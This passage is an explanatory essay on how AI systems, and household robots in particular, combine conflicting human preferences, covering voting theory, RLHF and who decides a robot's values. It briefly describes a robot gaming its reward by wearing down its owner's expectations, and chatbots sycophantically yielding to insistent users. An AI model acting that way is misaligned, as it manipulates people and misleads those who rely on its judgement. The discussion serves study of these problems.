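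In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) observed this reversal in a real training run. They simulated people who ranked colours in the same pattern as the allergy warnings, and trained a small language model on 2,048 of these people's comparisons. With three colours on offer, RLHF made the model name the compromise colour almost every time. Without the least popular colour, the model nearly always named the majority's favourite.

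Choosing B may be reasonable, because everybody ranks it first or second, while two people would rather the robot did nothing than interrupt. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring broadly acceptable options, at the risk of choosing bland ones. Including C also gives a rough measure of how strongly people object to A, since ranking A below C suggests a stronger objection than ranking it only below B.

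The result depends on choices nobody made with voting in mind. If engineers draw the options for each comparison at random, B wins when C makes up more than a fifth of the draws, and A wins when C makes up less. Many developers also replace the answers about each pair with the majority's answer before training. The reward model then ranks options by how many majority contests they win, which makes A the winner. People can also change the result by misreporting their preferences. If two of A's three supporters pretended to prefer doing nothing to telling the owner, A would win.

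Later training can magnify a small gap between scores, as with the robot and the cabinet drawers. Here $k$ again measures how hard the robot optimises. If the robot starts out equally likely to choose A or B, the gap of 0.31 makes B about 1.4 times as likely as A at $k = 1$ and about 21 times as likely at $k = 10$.

Real reward models also have to score options that nobody compared, so they can't set each option's score independently. This can break even the most basic guarantee, that an option everybody prefers gets the higher score. For example, a reward model might be able to judge a warning only by its loudness. Everyone prefers a clear voice to silence, and silence to an unintelligible murmur. The model learns that louder is better, because this fits two of the three comparisons, and so ranks the murmur above silence. Halpern and colleagues report proofs that such failures can occur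 in more realistic models, though perfect agreement is rare in practice.

### Four ways to tell the owner

Suppose the robot's planner lists four versions of B: a whisper in the kitchen, a message on the owner's phone, a note and a tap on the shoulder. If people hardly care which version it uses, they split evenly when they compare one with another. Each version then has an average support of 0.58, because most of its rivals are near-copies of it. A still has 0.6 and wins. Quiet warnings lose because the planner listed more versions of them, even though nobody's opinion changed.

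In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved that adding near-duplicate answers can change which answers standard reward training favors. In a test, they had a language model write descriptions of Paris and judge them as three kinds of reader, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The reward model gave descriptions of romance the highest average score at first, but favored art after the researchers added near-duplicate descriptions.

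Their remedy weights each option by how much of the space of possible options lies closest to it. Near-copies share a weight, so the four quiet warnings would together count about as much as one, and B would win again. In the Paris test, adding the duplicates hardly changed the weighted scores. But engineers have to decide how to measure closeness, and the test used a single prompt and simulated readers. Procaccia and colleagues draw no conclusion about how often near-duplicates cause trouble in practice.

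### What Arrow's theorem rules out

It is natural to look for a better voting rule. In the middle of the 20th century, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that any rule based only on people's rankings has to give something up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* lists the conditions:

- The result is always an ordering of the options, never a cycle.
- The rule works for any rankings people may have.
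- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the result.
- There is no single person whose strict preferences always prevail.
- The order of two options in the result depends only on how people rank those two.

With at least three options and two people, no rule meets all five conditions. The Borda rule fails the last, *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, because removing C reversed the order of A and B.

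Majority voting on each pair of options satisfies that condition but can produce a cycle. Suppose a robot can start the evening by cooking, doing the laundry or vacuuming. One resident ranks the chores in that order, another prefers laundry, then vacuuming, then cooking, and a third prefers vacuuming, then cooking, then laundry. Two of the three prefer cooking to laundry, two prefer laundry to vacuuming, and two prefer vacuuming to cooking.

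A robot maker therefore cannot promise a rule that takes any family's rankings and always treats them fairly in all five senses. Some rules can still be better than others, and some homes may never have a problem. For example, if three residents each have a favourite temperature and like others less the further they are from it, the middle favourite beats every alternative in a majority vote and no cycle can occur. A family may also be happy to break the ban on dictators for some decisions, such as by letting a teenager decide everything about her own desk. The theorem also applies only to rules that use rankings alone, so a maker can avoid it by finding out how much people care and using that information too.

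### Harsanyi's theorem and strength of feeling

Another economist, John Harsanyi, showed in 1955 what follows if that information is available. The theorem, which Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, condenses into one statement, concerns choices between gambles. It assumes that each person $i$ has a utility function $U_i$ and prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected utility. The robot's own choices must follow some utility function $W$ in the same way. Finally, whenever everyone is indifferent between two gambles, the robot must be indifferent too. Then

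$$W(x) = \sum_i w_i\,U_i(x) + c$$

for some weights $w_i$ and a constant $c$. If the robot must also prefer one gamble to another whenever somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the other, all the weights can be positive.

If two gambles give everyone the same expected utility, everyone is indifferent between them, so $W$ can depend only on the list of people's utilities. Flipping a coin between two gambles averages each person's utility, and it must also average $W$. The only functions that preserve every such average are weighted sums plus a constant.

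For anyone who accepts these assumptions, the theorem rules out giving extra priority to whoever is worst off, beyond what fixed weights allow, and valuing a fair procedure for its own sake. A mother with one pancake and two children may prefer tossing a coin to giving the pancake to Ana, but with equal weights the sum is the same for both plans. She could reasonably reject the assumption that the robot's choices must follow an expected utility.

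The theorem doesn't specify the weights, and most household quarrels are about the weights. Suppose Ines wants the robot to vacuum in the evening and Tom wants quiet. If each gets 1 for having their way and 0 otherwise, equal weights produce a tie. If engineers multiply Tom's numbers by ten, Tom gets his way. But Tom would make the same choices with either set of numbers, so the robot can't learn which set is right by watching him.

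Arrow thought that comparing utilities between people "has no meaning", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. This seems too strong for a home, where people make such comparisons all the time and usually keep quiet for someone with a migraine. The philosopher Jake Nebel describes a view of John Broome's that the comparison comes from these judgements. When a family decides that Tom's quiet matters more than Ines's clean floor, it is also deciding how their benefits compare. That is a sensible account of what the weights mean, but the robot still needs somebody to make the judgement.

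The economist Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi never connected this kind of utility with well-being, according to a comment on the forum post *Harsanyi's simple proof of utilitarianism*. The numbers describe how people choose between gambles, so if Tom is more cautious than Ines, his numbers will differ from hers even if both would enjoy getting their way equally.

### What anonymous comparisons lose

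Suppose utilities can be compared across people and run from 0 to 1. A company that collects only people's comparisons between options can still miss the option with the highest average utility. For example, a fifth of people might badly want the robot to announce itself before it enters a room (utility 1, against 0 for anything else), perhaps because they are blind or startle easily. The other four fifths might slightly prefer any of several quieter habits (utility 0.1, against 0 for the announcement).

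With an inverse temperature $\beta$ of 5, people in the minority choose the announcement 99% of the time, and people in the majority choose the quieter habit 62% of the time. The minority's preference is ten times as strong, but its answers are only about four times as far from an even split. Overall, each habit wins about half its comparisons, so the data give no sign that the announcement has a higher average utility (0.20) than the other habits (0.08 each).

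Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, built their central proof on an example like this. They define a method's *distortion* as the best achievable average utility divided by the average the method achieves, in the worst case. If each person gives one comparison, then with enough options no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

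which is about 2.5 for $\beta = 5$. Even unlimited data doesn't help. The Borda rule's distortion is higher than this, and the best guarantee they proved for it is the square of the formula, about 6.4.

RLHF can do far worse when training keeps the model close to its original behaviour, as training usually does. The worst case then grows exponentially with $\beta$. It arises when people mostly compared options that the model seldom produces, so the reward model is least accurate about the options the model does choose between. A robot maker could have this problem in ordinary kitchens if it collected comparisons of polished laboratory clips.

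These are worst cases, and a typical loss may be much smaller. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But they give a plausible example of the opposite danger, in which a chatbot for college applicants learns to leave out a grant for poorer students because most of its users are well off and would rather read about something else.

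Slightly richer questions can recover much of the missing information. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons from each person are enough to identify the kinds of people in the population and how common each kind is. The time someone takes to answer can also indicate how strongly they feel.

### Keeping the disagreement in the model

A reward model can learn a range of scores for each option instead of a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a dataset of chatbot replies in which half the comparisons were judged on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply, an ordinary reward model gave the harmful reply the higher score in 25% of cases. A model that learned a range and judged each reply by the low end did so in 13% of cases, and was only two percentage points less accurate about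 helpfulness.

At the dinner, a pessimistic score would count against A, which two people rank last. Such a score guards against acts that some people hate, but it doesn't identify the announcement that a minority badly needs. The range also doesn't show who disagrees or why.

In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) let the strength of preferences vary instead of using one value of $\beta$ for every comparison. They found that good average results can hide worse results for small groups, and that their method improved the average across groups on a dataset collected to capture differences in values. The method still trains a single model, so people who want opposite things get the same behaviour.

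Another option is to train a separate reward model for each group of people who answer alike, because the combined preferences of a mixed group may not fit the Bradley–Terry model even if each person's do (*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, 2025). But somebody has to define the groups, and small groups supply little data. A model can also match the overall average while being wrong about each group, as Wu and Bodhwani (2026) show in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*. In their example, 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group prefer an option, so a model that swaps the two groups still predicts the correct overall figure of 50%. And if members of two groups share a kitchen, the robot still needs a way to combine their reward models.

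### Protecting whoever does worst

One way to combine conflicting preferences is to choose the option whose lowest score is highest. Suppose Ines gives option X a score of 3 and option Y a score of 1, while Tom gives X a 0 and Y a 1. The lowest score is 0 for X and 1 for Y, so the robot chooses Y.

But comparisons reveal only the differences between a person's scores, so Tom's could equally well be 5 and 6. The lowest scores would then be 3 and 1, and the robot would choose X. A sum favours X in both cases. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that weighted sums, possibly with a constant added, are the only combinations that avoid this problem. A maker who wants to protect the worst-off therefore has to collect more than comparisons, such as what each person would find unacceptable. Choosing by the lowest score also gives great power to anyone who is hard to please.

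Multiplying people's utilities is a milder way to favour equality. Halpern and colleagues compare an option that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Both average 2, but for two people the products are 4 and 3, so multiplying favours the equal option. One comparison per person isn't enough to apply this rule either, because an indifferent population and a bitterly split one both give evenly divided answers.

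### Lotteries and Nash learning

When the three residents' majority preferences over chores form a cycle, choosing at random seems fairer than picking a winner. A *maximal lottery* is a set of probabilities such that, when people compare an option drawn from it with an option drawn in any other way, on average at least half of them prefer the first. In the chore example, each chore gets a probability of one third. If one option beats every other by a majority, as A does at the dinner, it gets all the probability.

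*Nash learning* trains a model towards the same result without computing any scores. The model plays against versions of itself, and the better player is the one whose behaviour people would more often prefer:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

Here $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that a person prefers what policy $\pi$ does to what policy $\pi'$ does. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained a model with one of these methods, it named the majority's colour whether or not the unpopular colour was an option. When the simulated preferences formed a cycle, it named each colour about a third of the time, while the model trained with RLHF settled on one arbitrary colour. Gölz and colleagues proved that Nash learning has the lowest distortion any method can guarantee from one anonymous comparison per person, even when training keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

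Maximal lotteries have the strongest all-round record of the methods here, but they follow the majority regardless of how strongly the minority feels. At the dinner, they always choose A, however much the other two people dread a scene. In a home with two parents and one teenager, the parents could win every vote. Adding near-copies of an option can also change the result, although adding exact copies can't. Finally, the method sometimes chooses at random, and few people would want a robot to decide that way whether to mention an allergy.

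### One act in one home

Nearly all this research concerns language models. The experiments had models name colours, describe Paris and rank chatbot replies, and none involved a robot. The theorems apply to any set of options, but several of their assumptions look different in a home.

Wu and Bodhwani distinguish representing a range of views from choosing one broadly acceptable response. A chatbot asked about a contested question can set out several opinions and leave the choice to the reader. A robot deciding whether to interrupt at the dinner table has to choose, because it can't both speak and keep quiet. If it describes the options and lets the owner decide, it has already told the owner what it might have kept quiet about.

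Physical closeness is also a poor guide to which acts are near-copies. Two ways of putting down a glass may differ by a centimetre, but in one of them the glass falls off the table. The weighting method of Procaccia and colleagues assumes that people's opinions change gradually as options change, so engineers using it would have to measure the distance between acts by their consequences rather than by the position of the gripper.

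A household robot knows who is answering and can ask Ines and Tom many questions each, so the limits on single anonymous comparisons no longer apply. With enough answers, the Bradley–Terry model recovers the differences between one person's utilities, multiplied by that person's $\beta$. Because of this multiplication, a teenager who always answers firmly will seem to care more than a grandmother who hesitates. Majority voting is less useful in a home than in a large population, since two people who disagree always tie.

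The robot will face many of the same choices again, so it can also alternate, giving Ines her clean floor on some evenings and Tom his quiet on others. Each of them gets a share without leaving the outcome to chance. To plan this, the robot has to compare whole weeks instead of single evenings, and none of the experiments here asked people to compare weeks. Alternating also works only for choices that recur. For example, if the robot doesn't mention the nuts tonight, mentioning them next Saturday won't help tonight's guest.

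## Whose values should a robot carry, and who decides

Every method of combining preferences has to specify whose preferences count and how much weight each person gets. A robot can't learn either by watching a household, because the household may disagree about them. Suppose Viktor buys a robot and tells it to serve dinner to himself, his mother and his two sons, and to give his wife, Mara, whatever is left when they have finished. Some evenings very little is left. Viktor calls this a family custom, and when the robot asks Mara, she says she prefers it that way. Even though the robot knows what everyone has asked for, it still needs a principle for dividing the food.

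### What the buyer wants, within limits

The simplest principle is that a robot should do what its owner wants unless that is illegal or dangerous. Owners know their homes far better than a company does, and they are entitled to live in ways their neighbours find odd. A robot with other priorities, like the one Russell imagined abandoning its family to help people in Sudan, would also be hard to sell.

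But a robot also affects people who didn't buy it. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) distinguishes *shareholders*, who make, sell, regulate or use a system, from *stakeholders*, who live with its effects. Viktor is a shareholder because he gives the robot its orders, and Mara is a stakeholder because she eats the leftovers. The groups often overlap, but LaCroix expects the most consequential failures where they don't.

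Defenders of the principle can answer that the limits are there to protect her. But serving somebody last is rarely illegal, so the limits would have to go beyond the law. They also can't come from Viktor's preferences, because those are what they are supposed to limit.

### A shared core with local variation

The limits could come from what nearly all societies value, such as helping kin and dividing things fairly. A maker would build these values into every robot and let each region set the rest, so the maker wouldn't have to choose between cultures.

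LaCroix objects that as more people are included, the set of things they all want shrinks to practically nothing. The values that remain, such as justice and welfare, are too vague to serve as a machine's objectives.

Such values can still rule out terrible acts, but they don't settle Mara's case, because fair division and deference to superiors are both core values. Following local custom doesn't help either, since the custom is itself in question.

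### Principles that people with different morals could accept

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argued that designers need principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, and don't have to discover the true morality. Designers could look for these principles where moral traditions already overlap, as many do on human rights. They could also use democratic procedures or John Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing which position they will occupy.

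Behind the veil of ignorance, people who might turn out to be either Viktor or Mara would hardly choose a rule that leaves one of them hungry at dinner. In experiments published in 2023, Laura Weidinger and colleagues asked people to choose a principle for an AI assistant. Those who didn't know their own position in the group more often wanted the assistant to help the worst-off member than those who did. Gabriel and Geoff Keeling later argued in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025) that a system's conduct must be justifiable to everyone it affects, so following the user's intentions is not enough.

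Viktor's mother could reply that the test is rigged, because asking people to forget whether they are the husband or the wife assumes that this shouldn't matter. She thinks it matters a great deal. She also never agreed to anything behind a veil of ignorance.

This is a serious objection, and the veil won't convince her that she is wrong. But it does give the maker a reason not to build her view into the robot. The maker sells to people who reject one another's morals, and it can more easily defend a rule that Mara could accept than one that works only if Mara has no say.

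### What people would want if they knew more

In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed *coherent extrapolated volition* as the goal for a superintelligent machine. The machine would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had become more like the people we wish we were. It would act where those improved wishes agree.

A modest version of Yudkowsky's idea is common sense at home, though he wasn't thinking of housework. Someone who asks for milk in their tea doesn't want milk that went sour overnight. Viktor may not have noticed that the pot is often empty before Mara eats, and might change his mind if he did.

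The problem gets harder the more the improved person differs from the real one. Nobody can check what a wiser Viktor would want, so a robot that acted on its guess could overrule the real Viktor on any subject. Two people may also disagree more as they learn more. A robot can avoid most of these problems by using its guess about what a wiser person would want only as a reason to inform people. It can mention the sour milk or the empty pot and let them decide whether to reconsider.

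### The norms of a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, argues that an AI system should follow standards that suit its social role and that the people concerned negotiate and agree on. The paper rejects a view behind much alignment research, that a system should satisfy its user's preferences as far as possible, or its users' combined preferences if it has several.

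People already judge human helpers this way. A good carer doesn't give a diabetic patient all the cake he asks for, and a good housekeeper doesn't decide whether to search a guest's handbag by adding up everyone's wishes. The role also explains why the robot that left for Sudan should have stayed to cook, since people don't think a housekeeper does wrong by turning up for work while others elsewhere are hungry.

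LaCroix offers indirect support with his "scaling hypothesis" that alignment gets harder as a system becomes more general, spreads to more settings and affects more kinds of people. He contrasts general-purpose systems with AlphaFold, which has the narrow, well-defined goal of predicting the shapes of proteins. A robot that only folds towels is closer to AlphaFold than one that also nurses a patient and minds the children.

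However, the norms of a role come from the past. For centuries, a good servant in many houses would have served Mara last without comment. Also, no human role has combined cleaning, babysitting and sending video to a company, so a robot that does all three has no existing norms to adopt. Negotiation is meant to deal with both problems, and roles do change. Nurses once had to carry out doctors' orders and now have a duty to question dangerous ones. But if Viktor negotiates for the whole family, the robot will end up with the old servant's role. Role norms therefore look like the best guide to a robot's everyday conduct, provided that the terms of the role pass something like Gabriel's test.

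### How Russell's answer changed

In 2015, Russell spoke of a robot that shares human values, but in *Human Compatible* (2019) he proposed a machine with no values of its own. His *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* restates the book's three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) compared the principles to Asimov's laws, "but with less naivete".

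Gardels's *Human-Compatible AI* reprints a passage from Russell's book in which Russell answers readers who ask whose values he would put into a machine. He replies that putting in values is "exactly the mistake I am saying we should avoid", because getting them exactly right is so difficult. Instead, the machine should learn to predict which life each person would prefer. It could keep billions of separate models, one for everyone on Earth. Russell didn't think this was too much to ask, since Facebook already maintained more than two billion profiles.

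The robot can learn what Viktor wants and what Mara wants without deciding whose values are better or averaging their preferences. It can learn how each of them takes their coffee, for example, without a theory of ethics. Russell adds that machines could get most moral dilemmas wrong without catastrophe for humanity. That is true, but individual people could still lose out.

The separate models don't fill the plates. Russell accepts that conflicting preferences require trade-offs, whether the choice falls to "an AI system, the UN, the Berggruen Institute, Microsoft, or God". His example is a machine that maximises the sum of everyone's utilities, which he says reflects the plurality of people's values automatically. Suppose the custom is worth 2 points each to Viktor, his mother and the two sons, and costs Mara 6. The total is

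$$4 \times 2 - 6 = 2,$$

so Mara eats last.

Russell also told Gardels that one person's right to life trumps another's deeply held religious belief "every time". Most people would agree, but this limit doesn't follow from adding up preferences, so someone has to build it in. Choosing to add up preferences rather than use some other rule is an ethical decision too. A robot with no wishes of its own can therefore still reflect its designers' ethics in how it makes trade-offs.

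Slides of a Russell talk from the Future of Life Institute (2019) mention a different way to set the weights, from work by Andrew Critch, Russell and Desai. If people disagree about what will happen, each person's weight can depend on how accurate their predictions turn out to be. Everyone has a reason to accept this in advance, because everyone expects to be right. In a family, though, it would gradually give the best forecaster control of the thermostat, and predicting well seems a poor reason for one person's comfort to outweigh everyone else's.

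### Cruel and envious wishes

The same slides propose to "zero out" preferences that come from sadism, pride or envy. Suppose that if the robot broke a girl's model aeroplane, she would lose 2 points of enjoyment and her brother would gain 3 from her tears. Simply adding the points favours breaking it. If the brother's enjoyment counts for nothing, the robot leaves the aeroplane alone, and few people would object.

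Envy is harder to handle. A robot could satisfy a child's wish to have the best bicycle in the house by damaging the other bicycles, so there is a case for ignoring envious wishes. But when Ben complains that Ana got both pancakes, he may be envious or he may be pointing out something unfair, and he would say much the same either way. A robot that mistook a complaint about unfairness for envy would ignore a child with a legitimate complaint. To ignore a preference because of its motive, a robot has to know the motive, which behaviour often doesn't reveal, and somebody has to decide which motives disqualify a preference. BBC Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us* leaves open whether machines should simply ignore envious preferences.

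Ignoring spite wouldn't help Mara, because nobody at the table wishes her harm. The others just like the custom.

### When Mara says she doesn't mind

Philosophers call a preference *adaptive* when people have come to want less because they could get no more. Amartya Sen warned that people deprived for a long time may report being content. Russell (2022) also notes in *If We Succeed* that culture and propaganda shape preferences so that people comply with those in power.

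If the robot accepts what Mara says, it may record her loss as 1 point instead of 6 and help keep the custom going. But disregarding what she says would treat a grown woman as unable to speak for herself, and being treated that way may be what put her in this position.

The robot has options between these two. Russell mentions a result that a robot that knows nothing about a person's preferences will still take "empowering" actions, which give the person more choices. Here the robot could cook a larger pot, set a portion aside and ask Mara again when she is alone. Eating last from a full pot harms her much less, and her answer is better evidence of what she wants once she has an alternative.

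This won't work if food is short or if Viktor forbids it, and a maker then has good reason to have the robot refuse to ration an adult's food on another adult's orders. Refusing has risks too, since Viktor may take his anger out on Mara. Reporting the family without her consent could also make things worse. Limiting what the robot itself will do to her is easier to justify than having it try to reform the household.

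### Preferences that the robot has changed

Suppose a robot earns more points the further dinner exceeds its owner's expectations. It can gain 2 points by cooking better, or by serving dull food for a month until she expects less. In Carroll's podcast interview, *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, Russell raises the general problem of machines that change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. Russell (2024), in *AI*, observes that politicians already do this and that "we don't need machines to do that".

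One remedy is to judge the robot by the preferences its owner had at the start. But a robot that arrived when a child was six would then have to serve her six-year-old tastes when she was sixteen. Russell asks whether a machine should help the person of today or the person of tomorrow, and doesn't claim to know. A robot can't avoid having some influence on children. If it reads them bedtime stories, it helps shape what they will care about. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, want systems to keep adapting as people's values change, which rules out fixing those values on the first day.

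A more promising rule would distinguish open from covert influence. The robot may tell its owner that lentils are cheap and healthy, but it shouldn't be rewarded for wearing down her standards. This rule would be hard to enforce because engineers can't observe how her tastes would have changed without the robot.

Some open influence is also uncomfortable. Russell told Carroll that machines will at some point have to stop tying people's shoelaces, because people don't want to become helpless. A robot that refuses to help its owner today for the sake of her future self may be right, but she will probably find the refusal annoying.

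### Letting people see the disagreement

In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue that combining people's values fairly is not enough, because people deal with a machine one conversation at a time. Ines may tell the robot that 21 °C is the only sensible temperature, and the robot agrees. An hour later, Tom argues for 18 °C, and it agrees with him too. The robot has represented both views, but neither partner has learned from it that the other has a point.

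They propose that a system should acknowledge the limits of any view it expresses, point out when values conflict, and change its position only for a reason. Their score covers the moments $T$ when a user insists without offering a new argument:

$$\text{PRS} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} S_t \, G_t \, \tilde{R}_t.$$

$S_t$ is 1 if the reply marks its view as partial, and $G_t$ is 1 if the reply names the conflict. $\tilde{R}_t$ is 1 if the model justifies keeping its position or changes it for a good reason, ½ in mixed cases, and 0 if it gives in without a good reason. The terms are multiplied, so a zero in any of them makes the score for that moment zero.

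The researchers tested two chatbots in conversations about contested claims, using 198 prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 for GPT-4o. Claude moved towards the insistent user's position 73% of the time and GPT-4o 81%. Only 18% of Claude's changes of position and 11% of GPT-4o's were made on principled grounds. Their average scores were 0.21 and 0.14, respectively, and both did worst on interpersonal and professional questions, where there were no facts to check. The test was small, the researchers wrote the insistent users' lines themselves, and newer models may do better. Coders also had to count ambiguous cases as giving in, which probably makes the models look somewhat worse than they were.

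Vishwarupe and colleagues ask whose idea of "principled" the score uses. Some judges might count a grandmother's "we have always done it this way" as a reason, while others might see it as mere pressure. They suggest stating several standards and reporting scores under each.

For a robot, the proposal suits disagreements between equals that can wait, such as the one about the thermostat. It doesn't tell the robot what to do if Ines and Tom still disagree. It could also do harm where one person has power over another. A robot that announced over dinner that Mara had privately complained would harm her by making the disagreement visible.

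### Defaults and settings

The maker chooses the robot's default behavior, including when it asks questions, what it records and which orders it refuses. Many owners will probably never change these defaults. The buyer controls the settings, but only to the extent that the robot's model follows them. The small models in RobotValues mostly didn't follow requests that went against their usual choice.

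Whose values a robot follows depends largely on who holds the account. If Viktor is the only registered user, the robot treats his preferences as instructions and Mara's as observations at best. A maker could give every adult in the home a profile and a private way to object, and could prevent owners from changing the robot's rules on some matters, such as secret filming. LaCroix warns that counting more people makes a system's objective harder to define, but a home adds only a few people, and the robot already has to cook for them.

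### What the law covers

Law takes some choices away from makers and buyers, mostly to prevent injuries. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, goes slightly beyond physical safety. Makers of machines that share a space with people must also consider the psychological stress that interacting with the machines can cause. Where relevant, a machine that changes its own behaviour must communicate what it is about to do and why. The regulation leaves certain household appliances to other product laws, so the maker of a humanoid robot that washes dishes must first establish which rules apply.

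The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans AI that uses manipulative techniques, or exploits people's age, disability or social or economic situation, to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban could cover a robot that talks a confused elderly man into buying expensive subscriptions, but probably not one that gradually gets its owner to accept worse meals.

The Act as adopted also requires developers of systems it classes as high-risk to manage risks to fundamental rights. Those duties start no earlier than August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. The Act's duties on people who deploy AI don't cover personal, non-professional use, so Viktor has none. EU data protection law similarly exempts purely household activities, but not the company that receives the robot's video.

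The main international safety standard for personal care robots, ISO 13482, dates from 2014. It covers hazards to people and, where appropriate, to domestic animals and property, and it treats wrong autonomous decisions as a source of hazards. But it gives no guidance on whose wishes should prevail. A British guide to ethical robot design, BS 8611, discusses deception and loss of privacy, but following it is voluntary.

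None of these rules deals with fairness at the dinner table. Other laws may cover the worst cases. For example, controlling or coercive behaviour within a family, which could include withholding food, has been a crime in England and Wales since 2015. But that law applies to Viktor and places no duty on the robot's maker.

Russell's 2024 talk suggests that regulators could go further by listing some clearly unacceptable acts and making developers show that their systems won't commit them. He considers "safe" too general to define, partly because it depends on culture. His examples of unacceptable acts include an AI system copying itself without permission or advising terrorists on biological weapons. A list for household robots might include withholding medicine and filming people secretly. Such a list could stop a robot from helping someone starve his wife, but it can't tell the robot how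 to divide dinner fairly.

### A values industry and its customers

Russell's 2015 prediction of a "values industry" relied on commerce to get values right. In *If We Succeed*, he still expected economic incentives to support strict standards early on, because one company's failures would damage the whole industry. This argument is persuasive for disasters that buyers can see and hate, such as a robot cooking a cat, because no company will knowingly sell a robot that does that.

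The incentive is much weaker when the harm falls on someone other than the buyer. Viktor is a satisfied customer, and a company that refuses his order may lose him to one that doesn't. Vishwarupe and colleagues see the same bias in how companies run chatbots, where user feedback rewards agreement.

Another worry is that a few firms will set norms for everyone. LaCroix points out that a small number of organisations can affect millions of people in many cultures. If a Californian company decides that its robots should tell parents what they find in a teenager's room, a software update gives families in Jakarta and Athens the same rule. However, regulators and journalists can watch a few companies more easily than hundreds.

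More competition would give families a wider choice of values, which would be an improvement for many purposes. A family that keeps a religious diet or takes its shoes off at the door should be able to buy a robot that respects this. But competition does not resolve disagreements within a household. Some company would sell Viktor a "traditional family" package, and he would choose it for everyone in his home.

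LaCroix asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up for it, and he wants affected people to be able to contest the answer. For household robots, makers would at least have to publish their defaults and accept complaints from people who aren't customers. Mara would need a way to complain without using Viktor's account.
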